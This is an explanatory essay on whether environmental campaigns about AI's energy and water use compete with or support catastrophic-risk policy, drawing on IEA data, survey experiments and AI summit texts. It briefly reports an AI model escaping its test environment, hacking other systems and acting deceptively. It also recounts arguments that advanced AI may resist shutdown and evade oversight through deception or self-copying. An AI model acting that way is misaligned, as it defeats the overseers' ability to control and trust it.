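# Whether environmental framings of AI harm compete with or support catastrophic risk policy

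## Three agendas for AI policy and how they could help or hinder one another

Environmental framings of AI harm focus on the electricity, water and land that AI uses and the emissions and pollution it causes. Two other arguments for regulating AI are that automated systems treat people unequally and that advanced systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Supporters of all three want governments to do more, and they often lobby the same legislators in the same year. Activists and researchers disagree about whether the environmental case draws time and attention away from policy on catastrophic risk or helps to build it.

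### What each agenda fears and asks for

Environmental campaigners focus on data centers, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. A typical example is *The Problem of Data Centers*, which the AI Now Institute, a US research and advocacy group, wrote for local campaigners. The institute blames data centers for new gas plants, coal plants staying open, higher household electricity bills, and air pollution that could cause an estimated 1,300 premature deaths a year in the US by 2030. It also says a single site can use as much water as a city of 50,000 people. These figures come from an advocacy group, which gathered them from other groups' estimates. The demands, made mostly to towns, counties and states, are for zoning limits, an end to tax breaks, disclosure rules, and moratoriums (temporary legal halts on building).

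The fairness agenda is policy aimed at discrimination, unequal treatment and unequal access caused by AI. Civil rights groups and much of the academic field of AI ethics support it. They focus on systems already in use, such as facial recognition that lets police track people, or software that ranks job applicants and marks some groups down. They want audits, limits on the worst uses, and a way to contest a machine's decision. For example, New York City has since 2023 required employers to get an independent bias audit of software that screens candidates.

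Catastrophic risk policy aims to prevent mass-casualty misuse of advanced AI, such as help with a biological weapon, and loss of human control over it. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out the argument about control in steps. Machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world are possible and may arrive soon. Unless developers take great care, such a machine may have goals that differ from human ones. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, so it could come into conflict with people without anyone intending it. Those who accept this argument include many AI safety researchers and two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, to be required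 to run safety tests before release and report serious incidents. Some also want a halt to development.

The three agendas overlap. Häggström treats the energy use and carbon footprint of AI as part of AI ethics, along with bias and privacy, as was usual for years. A well-known 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which compared language models to "stochastic parrots", covered both the carbon emissions from training and the prejudices in training data.

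### How much electricity data centers use, and how much of it is AI

A megawatt is a rate of electricity use. *Artificial intelligence*, an overview by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts and a very large AI center at more than 100, which it equates with the electricity use of 100,000 households. One megawatt therefore supplies about a thousand homes. A megawatt-hour is the energy used at that rate in one hour, enough by the same ratio to supply one home for about six weeks. World totals are measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million megawatt-hours.

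The world's data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The agency's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts 2025 consumption at 485 TWh, up 17%, and projects 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so the sector's share had risen to about 1.7%. The agency's newest projection, from November 2026, is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

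Most of this consumption is not from AI, since data centers also store email, stream films and process payments. A campaigner who quotes the sector's total as AI's consumption overstates it about threefold. The IEA separates out "AI-focused" centers, those with large numbers of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that their use will more than triple between 2025 and 2030, to around 465 TWh. Slides of the same title, presented by the agency's Natalie Kauf (2026), show conventional centers growing by 40% over the same years.

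At those growth rates, AI-focused centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, a third of the 465 TWh projected for 2030. Conventional centers should use about 485 TWh in 2030, which implies about 345 TWh in 2025 and leaves 140 TWh of the sector's total for AI. Both estimates put AI-focused centers at about 30% of the sector's electricity use in 2025, or half a percent of the world's.

| Year | All data centers | Share of world electricity | AI-focused centers |
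|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 1.5% | about 95–105 TWh (estimate) |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% | about 140–155 TWh (estimate) |
| 2030 (April 2026 projection) | 950 TWh | 3% | 465 TWh |

The estimate for 2024 comes from the IEA's finding that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. By this estimate, they accounted for roughly 50 of the 70 TWh that the whole sector added. The split is approximate because ordinary data centers also run some AI and AI-focused ones do some other work. Forecasts beyond 2030 are even less certain. The IEA's 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 TWh to more than 1,700 TWh.

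Data centers use a few percent of the world's electricity, which would not by itself create a political movement. But their demand is concentrated in particular places, and people who live nearby have little reason to care about the global percentage. The IEA expects the sector's emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. In the US, however, nearly half of the extra electricity used by 2030 will probably go to data centers, and Kauf reported that 19 of the 21 large AI centers under construction there are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

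### Counting computation

Catastrophic risk policy uses a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers by a computer, such as a single multiplication. (FLOP/s is the rate per second.) Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. The largest training runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one sum per second without sleeping, they would need about 40 million years to match that.

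Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. It matters as much as training to the environmental agenda because both draw on the same grid. A simple text answer now uses very little energy. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with one would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use. Generating video, or having a model work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Because of these uses, total consumption keeps rising even though the energy needed for any given task falls at least tenfold a year.

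A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, much as they use a vehicle's weight to decide which drivers need a truck license. Weight is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a vehicle is, but officials can write it into a rule. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

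Training compute becomes a worse proxy for a model's capability over time. The IEA cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations a little over two years later, using a tenth of the compute and staying under the threshold. People concerned with a town's water or power supply don't have this problem, because a megawatt puts the same strain on the grid however capable the model is.

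### The quarrel of 2023

The AI ethics and AI safety communities were on poor terms before most of the public had heard of either. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the two communities despised each other. Häggström, who recounts this, thinks the quip is exaggerated but truer than one would wish.

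The dislike became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that talk of powerful future minds drew attention from the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, gathered signatures from prominent people for a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

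The fullest version of the objection came from four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They objected to calling extinction risk a "global priority", though they did not want research on extreme risks to stop. People have finite attention, they argued, academics can study only so much, and governments can pass only so many laws each year, so putting extinction first must lower the priority of surveillance, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers. They also thought a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, and their argument depends heavily on this. A reader who thinks the danger is real can accept that attention is finite and still want extinction near the top of the list.

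Häggström began his essay expecting to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. On the safety side, Hinton, for example, ranked the threat from smarter machines above bias and discrimination but said that bias also needed to be confronted urgently. Häggström says his sympathies are with AI safety, and his survey of the literature is informal, but his finding fits the exchanges published that year.

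The environment played a small part in the earlier argument between the other two agendas. Richards and colleagues listed climate change among the causes that talk of extinction might crowd out, but they called AI's own emissions minuscule even compared with those from the rest of computing. That comparison no longer holds, because AI-focused centers use about 30% of data center electricity. Campaigners against data centers now have an agenda that draws little on the earlier argument.

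### Four questions

In a few paragraphs Richards and colleagues moved from the number of laws a government can pass to research funding to human attention, as though a loss in one were a loss in all. These are different things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

1. Do the agendas compete for public attention?
2. Do they compete for space in texts and legislative sessions?
3. Do they form working coalitions?
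4. Do they need the same information or the same legal powers?

Häggström offers a simple model of attention. Let A be the attention paid to one worry about AI, B the attention paid to another, and C the total, so that B = C − A. If C is fixed, any gain for A is an equal loss for B. But news about the first worry may convince people that AI in general deserves their concern, which increases C. If C grows by more than A, B grows too. The model does not determine which of these happens, and researchers have run experiments to find out.

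Policy bandwidth, the limited attention, staff time, agenda space and political capital that governments can give to a subject, does not expand as readily as public concern. Legislative sessions end on fixed dates, and summit declarations have limited space. A measure written for one purpose can also interfere with another. Richards and colleagues feared that limits on the open release of models, meant to prevent a catastrophe, would hamper efforts to make AI systems transparent and to prevent monopolies. However, much environmental policy is made outside the committees that handle frontier models, by bodies such as county zoning boards, which would not be writing rules for safety testing even if they had no data centers to review.

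Coalition members need to agree on a policy more than on the reasons for it. A moratorium on data centers would please both a resident who dreads the noise and a researcher who wants AI development to slow down, though their beliefs about the technology may contradict each other. The AI Now Institute describes the building boom as speculative, driven by demand that may never appear, while many people who fear catastrophe expect AI to become enormously capable within years. A developer could also easily split the alliance by offering clean power, recycled cooling water and a promise on household bills, which would meet most of the environmental objections but none of those about catastrophic risk.

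Information and powers are the least discussed of the four, and here the agendas may overlap without anyone planning it. Energy planners want to know who is building what, where, and how much power it will draw, and they often cannot find out. The IEA had to estimate the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business from figures for its water demand, and it has asked technology companies for more systematic disclosure. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid passed 230,000 megawatts in January 2026, compared with a record peak demand of 85,000, and nobody knows how many of those projects are real. An official watching for very large training runs would want some of the same facts. Richards and colleagues, despite their doubts about extinction, called the expansion of AI's infrastructure and energy footprint a "checkpoint under human control". The overlap is limited, though, because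 annual electricity use does not show how much went to training and how much to inference, and converting megawatts into FLOP requires further assumptions about the chips and how heavily they are used. The powers differ too, since a regulator who can refuse a grid connection may have no right to ask what a model can do.

The answers can therefore differ. A voter angry about her electricity costs may become more worried about AI of every kind, while her state senator still has time for only one AI bill. Two camps can campaign together and win a moratorium without learning anything about the models already running elsewhere. A reporting duty, which legally requires specified information to be given to an authority or the public, could provide the government with useful facts about frontier developers even if the energy officials who wrote it knew nothing about compute thresholds.

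## Experiments on whether one worry about AI crowds out another

The distraction argument holds that attention to one danger from AI reduces attention to another, and eventually policy on it. Critics of extinction warnings made this argument in 2023, and others have repeated it since. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2024), for example, argues that headlines about extinction draw attention away from who gets AI's benefits and who bears its risks. The environmental version holds that present harms draw attention away from catastrophic ones, as when a news story about a data center's water supply takes the place of one about AI and biological weapons. Both versions depend on three premises.

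1. People have a limited amount of attention or worry to give.
2. When one AI risk gains some of it, the loss falls on another AI risk, and not on sport, crime or the price of food.
3. A risk that loses public attention also loses hearings, bills, staff and money.

Surveys that follow people through a crisis can test whether attention and worry are limited. An experiment best tests whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another, because researchers randomly assign which risk each person reads about. Surveys of the public cannot settle whether attention affects policy, because that depends on how legislatures respond.

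Some critics make a version of this argument that doesn't depend on scarcity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from editorials and interviews. These critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies keep the discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write bills about systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and his colleagues find little support for the claims about investment and executives. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm, and extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics and others with no company to protect.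 Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party, though its reasoning is easy to check.

### Limits on worry and limits on attention

Psychologists studied whether one worry crowds out another long before anyone applied the question to AI. In the 1990s Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when something else becomes more alarming. Doubts about climate change grew during the 2008 recession, which seemed to support her idea.

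Covid was a harder test of whether one worry crowds out another. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Concern about climate change barely fell. Three of the four ratings of its seriousness showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

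The topics people discussed did change. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during its first six months. Tweets about Covid made up only 1.5% of the total, far too few to cause that drop just by diluting the share.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the US, Italy and China worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is.

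*COVID-19, climate change and the finite pool of worry*, a study of tweets from 2019 to 2021, did find fewer posts about climate change on days with more Covid cases and deaths, and presented this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But tweet counts measure what people are talking about, so a limit on attention would explain the result just as well as a limit on worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress and sleep among young people, describes the evidence as mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

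It's unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Covid and climate change have little to do with each other, whereas the same few companies build the data centers and the frontier models. Bad news about one may therefore remind people of the other, which would make competition between the two worries less likely. But Evensen and colleagues suspect that concern about the climate held up because it had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Fear of an AI catastrophe is newer and, for most people, weaker, so it might be easier to displace.

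### What extinction headlines do to concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

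Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening passage. Another read five about harms AI is doing now, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

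Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Some results will look significant by chance in that many tests, so they also reported p-values adjusted for this. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as significant.

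| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
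| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In May, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, the only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. In February, the headlines raised concern about immediate harms.

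A small or noisy study can miss a real effect. The published June estimates and their unadjusted p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. So if extinction headlines lower concern about present harms, they probably do so by no more than a fifth of a point out of ten. This is good evidence against the claim that the headlines crowd out that concern just after people read them, but little evidence about the effect of months of coverage, in which editors also choose which stories to leave out.

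Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if one of them could end humanity, and is a reason not to rely too heavily on these scales. Hoes described the finding in more cautious terms than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that talking about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

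### Whether reading about present harms lowers concern about catastrophe

The group that read about present harms is the relevant one for anyone worried about environmental campaigns. If reading about those harms made people less afraid of a catastrophe, then concern about present harms would be crowding out concern about catastrophic ones. Hoes and Gilardi chart this group's ratings of existential risk beside the other groups' ratings, but the article doesn't report an estimate of the difference. Another researcher could calculate it from their published data.

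Even that calculation might not apply to environmental concerns. The article's examples of immediate harm are biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, and its main text never mentions electricity, water or emissions. An advocate who cites it as proof that data center campaigns leave concern about catastrophe intact is therefore going beyond the published results in two ways. The result also can't simply be reversed. Worry about present harms was stronger to begin with, so its persistence after a story about catastrophe doesn't show that the weaker worry about catastrophe would persist after a story about present harms.

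In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's electricity use and carbon emissions, which compared AI's future electricity demand with that of whole countries. Others read about how AI could save energy in buildings, and a control group read nothing. Half the readers of each text saw it credited to a scientist and half to a news report, but the source made almost no difference.

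One of its figures, an estimate that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 TWh a year, was badly out of date. That is more than seven times the IEA's current upper estimate for replacing every conventional internet search with AI. Its broader projection, that AI's electricity consumption could grow by 85 to 134 TWh a year, has proved more accurate.

On a scale from −100 to +100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and on humanity by 10.5 points, though the text was only about energy and climate. Views of AI's effect on their own life and work fell by almost 6 points each, but those results disappeared without the control variables. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points, from an already favorable average of 42. This small increase is statistically significant only because the researchers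 had predicted its direction in advance.

The drop in the humanity rating suggests that worry about one harm from AI increases worry about others, whereas the distraction argument predicts that it would reduce it. But climate change also harms humanity, so someone who has just learned that AI makes it worse might lower the rating without becoming any more afraid of a rogue system. Brodeur and colleagues didn't ask about catastrophe or laws on safety testing, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

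A registered US trial, *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, uses material closer to what local campaigners say. A third of its 1,400 planned participants will receive information about local harm, such as water shortages due to data centers. Its stated outcomes are attitudes and the use of AI tools. An inexpensive experiment that is still missing would show one group a news story about a data center's water and power use, show another group nothing, and ask both about loss of control over AI, biological weapons and safety laws.

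### Leading with nearby harms

Advocates who want public support for catastrophic risk policy also need to decide what to talk about first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to press for AI regulation. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would be most and which least likely to make the person act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

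Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So of the two dangers that catastrophic risk policy addresses, only loss of control seems hard to persuade people about.

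None of the study's six themes was environmental, even though 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact in AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). The study therefore doesn't show whether a message about water would beat one about jobs, or even one about extinction. Its method also can't detect crowding out. People had to choose between messages, so one could come last even if they found it very worrying, and the study didn't measure whether reading about jobs made them care less about extinction.

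Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms people already recognize and using the resulting pressure to win laws that also help against catastrophes. For example, anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that the pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots, and that communicators would have to deliberately connect the harms to catastrophic risks.

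The environmental version of this strategy looks weaker. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the fault is in the model, so testing models is a natural response. But if a town's wells are running low, the natural response is to limit water use, which a developer can do without anyone examining a model. Disclosure rules are the most likely exception, since environmental advocates and people worried about catastrophic risk both want to know a site's size and power supply.

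The foundation's surveys suggest that the same people may hold both worries. In June 2025 it polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 types by their attitudes. People in one type, "World Guardians", worry more than average about climate change, and 57% of them also worry about AI making decisions in war. Sixty percent think there is too little regulation of AI, more than in any other type. These results don't show that either worry causes the other.

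The newest evidence comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In July and August 2026 the firm played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. The script it recommends combines the environmental and catastrophic risk agendas. It begins with current problems such as data centers, then covers a recent incident, then catastrophe, and ends with proposed laws, including federal testing of AI systems, incident reporting and more say for citizens over data centers.

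The July script failed when it moved from present harms to catastrophe. Its warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, persuaded many liberals but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

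Talk of data centers and jobs led people to concern about catastrophe only when combined with a real incident. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the research, and it describes no trial of a script that left out the present harms, so it is impossible to tell whether mentioning those harms helped. The Seismic Foundation says extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. The result complicates that explanation, because participants in August were willing to think about it once they had an example.

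### From public worry to legislation

There is little sign that extinction warnings drew money or attention away from work on AI's present harms in 2023, when the warnings were widespread and such effects should have begun to appear. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also renewed its support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, with a slightly larger grant over a shorter period. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for eight of ten well-known AI ethics advocates and organizations were higher after the spring's warnings than before them. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

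This is weak evidence, because interest in AI was rising generally. Ethics groups might have gained even more without the extinction debate, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead. Still, it counts against the more dramatic predictions. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, later said he had been wrong. He thought the argument had proved wrong both as a claim about individual opinion and as a claim about the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the ethics and safety camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's work while mostly refusing to cooperate.

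AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, disagrees about the coalitions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object to reasoning that multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, so that no present harm can compete. They note that an influential essay using this reasoning never mentions the environmental damage from the energy used to build superintelligence.

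Their evidence that such ideas steer policy is about money and staff. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had directed $336 million to the field. In 2022 a fellowship it funded placed a technology adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A survey experiment can't refute this evidence, because an adviser can shape a bill even if no voter's opinion has changed.

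But the Heinrich case shows only access. To demonstrate distraction, Loi and colleagues would need to identify a bill or hearing on present harms that his office dropped, or at least a difference between his record and those of similar senators without such an adviser, and they do neither. The mechanism they describe is still plausible, and it would work equally well for environmental groups that placed their own people in legislators' offices.

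Public opinion experiments also leave out the limits on a legislature's time. Survey respondents can rate every risk nine out of ten without having to choose between them, so crowding out could be severe in a statehouse even if it is absent among voters. The Seismic Foundation's forced choices are closer to what a committee chair faces, and respondents chose other concerns over existential risk. A legislator who followed those rankings would take up AI's effects on jobs and children first and might never get to loss of control, even if constituents feared it.

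Public opinion may have little influence on AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, and they cite research showing that officials and organized interests mostly decide matters the public ranks low. People can also support a policy without fearing the harm it is meant to prevent. In Engagious' July groups, participants backed all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds for voters generally, a campaign about water bills could leave fear of AI unchanged, or even reduce it, without weakening support for safety legislation.

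None of these studies recruited legislators or their staff. Researchers could, for example, send some legislative offices letters about data centers and others letters about dangerous AI models, then compare the bills and hearings that followed. Without such an experiment, evidence on whether the two issues compete for policymakers' attention has to come from what governments did when they were considering both.

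## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, and the statements of late 2026

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced a short, nonbinding text that the participating governments had to agree on. One worry about AI might crowd out another in a text that short, even if it doesn't do so among survey respondents. Catastrophic risk took up much of the first two summits' texts but was absent from the third, which included a paragraph on energy. Judging by the timing alone, energy seems to have replaced catastrophic risk.

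### What the summit texts contain

The counts below come from the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley Park, the three texts of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi.

A sentence counts toward catastrophic risk if it concerns severe or catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of human control, or the risks and safety of frontier or advanced models. General promises of trustworthy AI don't count, because all four summits made them. A sentence counts toward environment if it concerns AI's own use of energy or natural resources, or its effect on the planet, but praise for AI as a tool against climate change doesn't count. The last column covers any mention of bias, equality, diversity, inclusion,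 or wider access to AI and its benefits. One sentence can count in several columns. Each bulleted item counts as a sentence, and the totals exclude titles, notes, lead-ins to lists, and signatories' names.

| Summit | All sentences | Catastrophic risk | Environment | Fairness and inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 32 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (three texts) | 76 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
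| Paris, February 2025 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 29 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Another reader using the same rule might classify a few sentences in the last column differently, because "inclusive" often means little more than a wish to invite more countries. The zero for Paris is also slightly strict, since one sentence in the Paris statement praises earlier cooperation on AI safety without naming any danger.

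Between the Seoul and Paris summits, the number of sentences on catastrophic risk fell from 18 to zero, while the number on the environment stayed at three. The environmental text therefore didn't displace the safety text. The Paris statement is only a third as long as the Seoul texts combined, and it could have kept every sentence about weapons and risk thresholds and still been shorter than the Seoul texts.

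Sentence counts don't measure how diplomats spent their time, though. A team that spends months arranging an energy initiative has less time to negotiate risk thresholds, even if the final document has space for both. Knowing what each host wanted helps in judging how the diplomats divided their time.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they named problems of control. They also called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation critically important, so their declaration covered two of the three agendas. It mentions clean energy and climate only as fields where AI could be useful.

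In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on safety science, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. The ministers' statement contains 16 of the 18 sentences on catastrophic risk from Seoul, and it covers the subject in much more detail than the Bletchley text. The ministers described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which these risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

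The same ministers asked developers to consider their energy and resource consumption, and encouraged low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centers. According to Asia Business Daily, they had discussed AI's possible side effects on energy, the environment and employment. South Korea, the host, also had a commercial interest in the subject. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) links the statement to the country's plans to develop low-power chips.

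Environmental text therefore first appeared at the summits in the document with the most specific safety text of the series. The share of sentences about catastrophic risk fell from 44% at Bletchley Park to 24% in Seoul, mostly because the Seoul texts covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. Only three of the 76 sentences in the Seoul texts are about the environment.

AI companies separately promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks for their models, under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They have made no comparable promise at any summit since.

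### Paris

The Paris participants wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". That is hard to accept after Seoul, though it may be true of the Paris format, which included companies and campaigners as well as governments. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact, set up with the International Energy Agency, and spoke of encouraging investment in sustainable hardware, infrastructure and models, but they set no targets for any of this.

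The Paris statement addresses safety in three sentences near the end. The first links the benefits of AI to "Trust and Safety". In the second, the participants commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. In the third, they promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue their work on transparency. The statement doesn't include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose in time for Paris.

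The safety text was already this thin before the leaders met. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated January 30, 11 days before the summit opened, and the final version is almost identical. The drafters later filled in the number of countries, named the founders of a project on public interest AI, and added a note limiting the statement to civil uses. So last-minute bargaining in Paris can't explain the missing safety text, although earlier negotiations might.

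A simpler explanation is that the organizers didn't believe in the danger. Transformer reports that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. An organizer with that view would have left the subject out whether or not France cared about energy.

The critics Transformer interviewed didn't blame the energy paragraph either. Andrea Miotti of the AI safety campaign group ControlAI called the draft a wasted opportunity to build on Bletchley Park and Seoul. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, found nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance group The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward", and it matched recommendations his organization had received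 in a consultation before the summit. He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and saw no conflict between those efforts and the observatory.

The scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, were also disappointed with the Paris summit. Bengio said that it had missed its chance, and that major risks could arrive soon enough that world leaders needed to take them much more seriously. Amodei wanted the next summit to focus on the risks of AI, its economic effects and the need for democracies to keep the lead. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quotes both, and neither statement mentions energy or the climate.

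AlgorithmWatch took a more favorable view of the sustainability debate. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, two of its directors, Müller and Spielkamp, were glad that the sustainability of AI itself had become an issue in international politics, and thought it would remain one. But they were scathing about the French government's response. France had announced a Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose founding document, they wrote, contained no enforceable obligations and stressed that its efforts were nonbinding. They considered it window-dressing and wouldn't join. They also objected to President Emmanuel Macron's slogan "plug, baby, plug", which advertised France's nuclear power to companies looking for data center sites.

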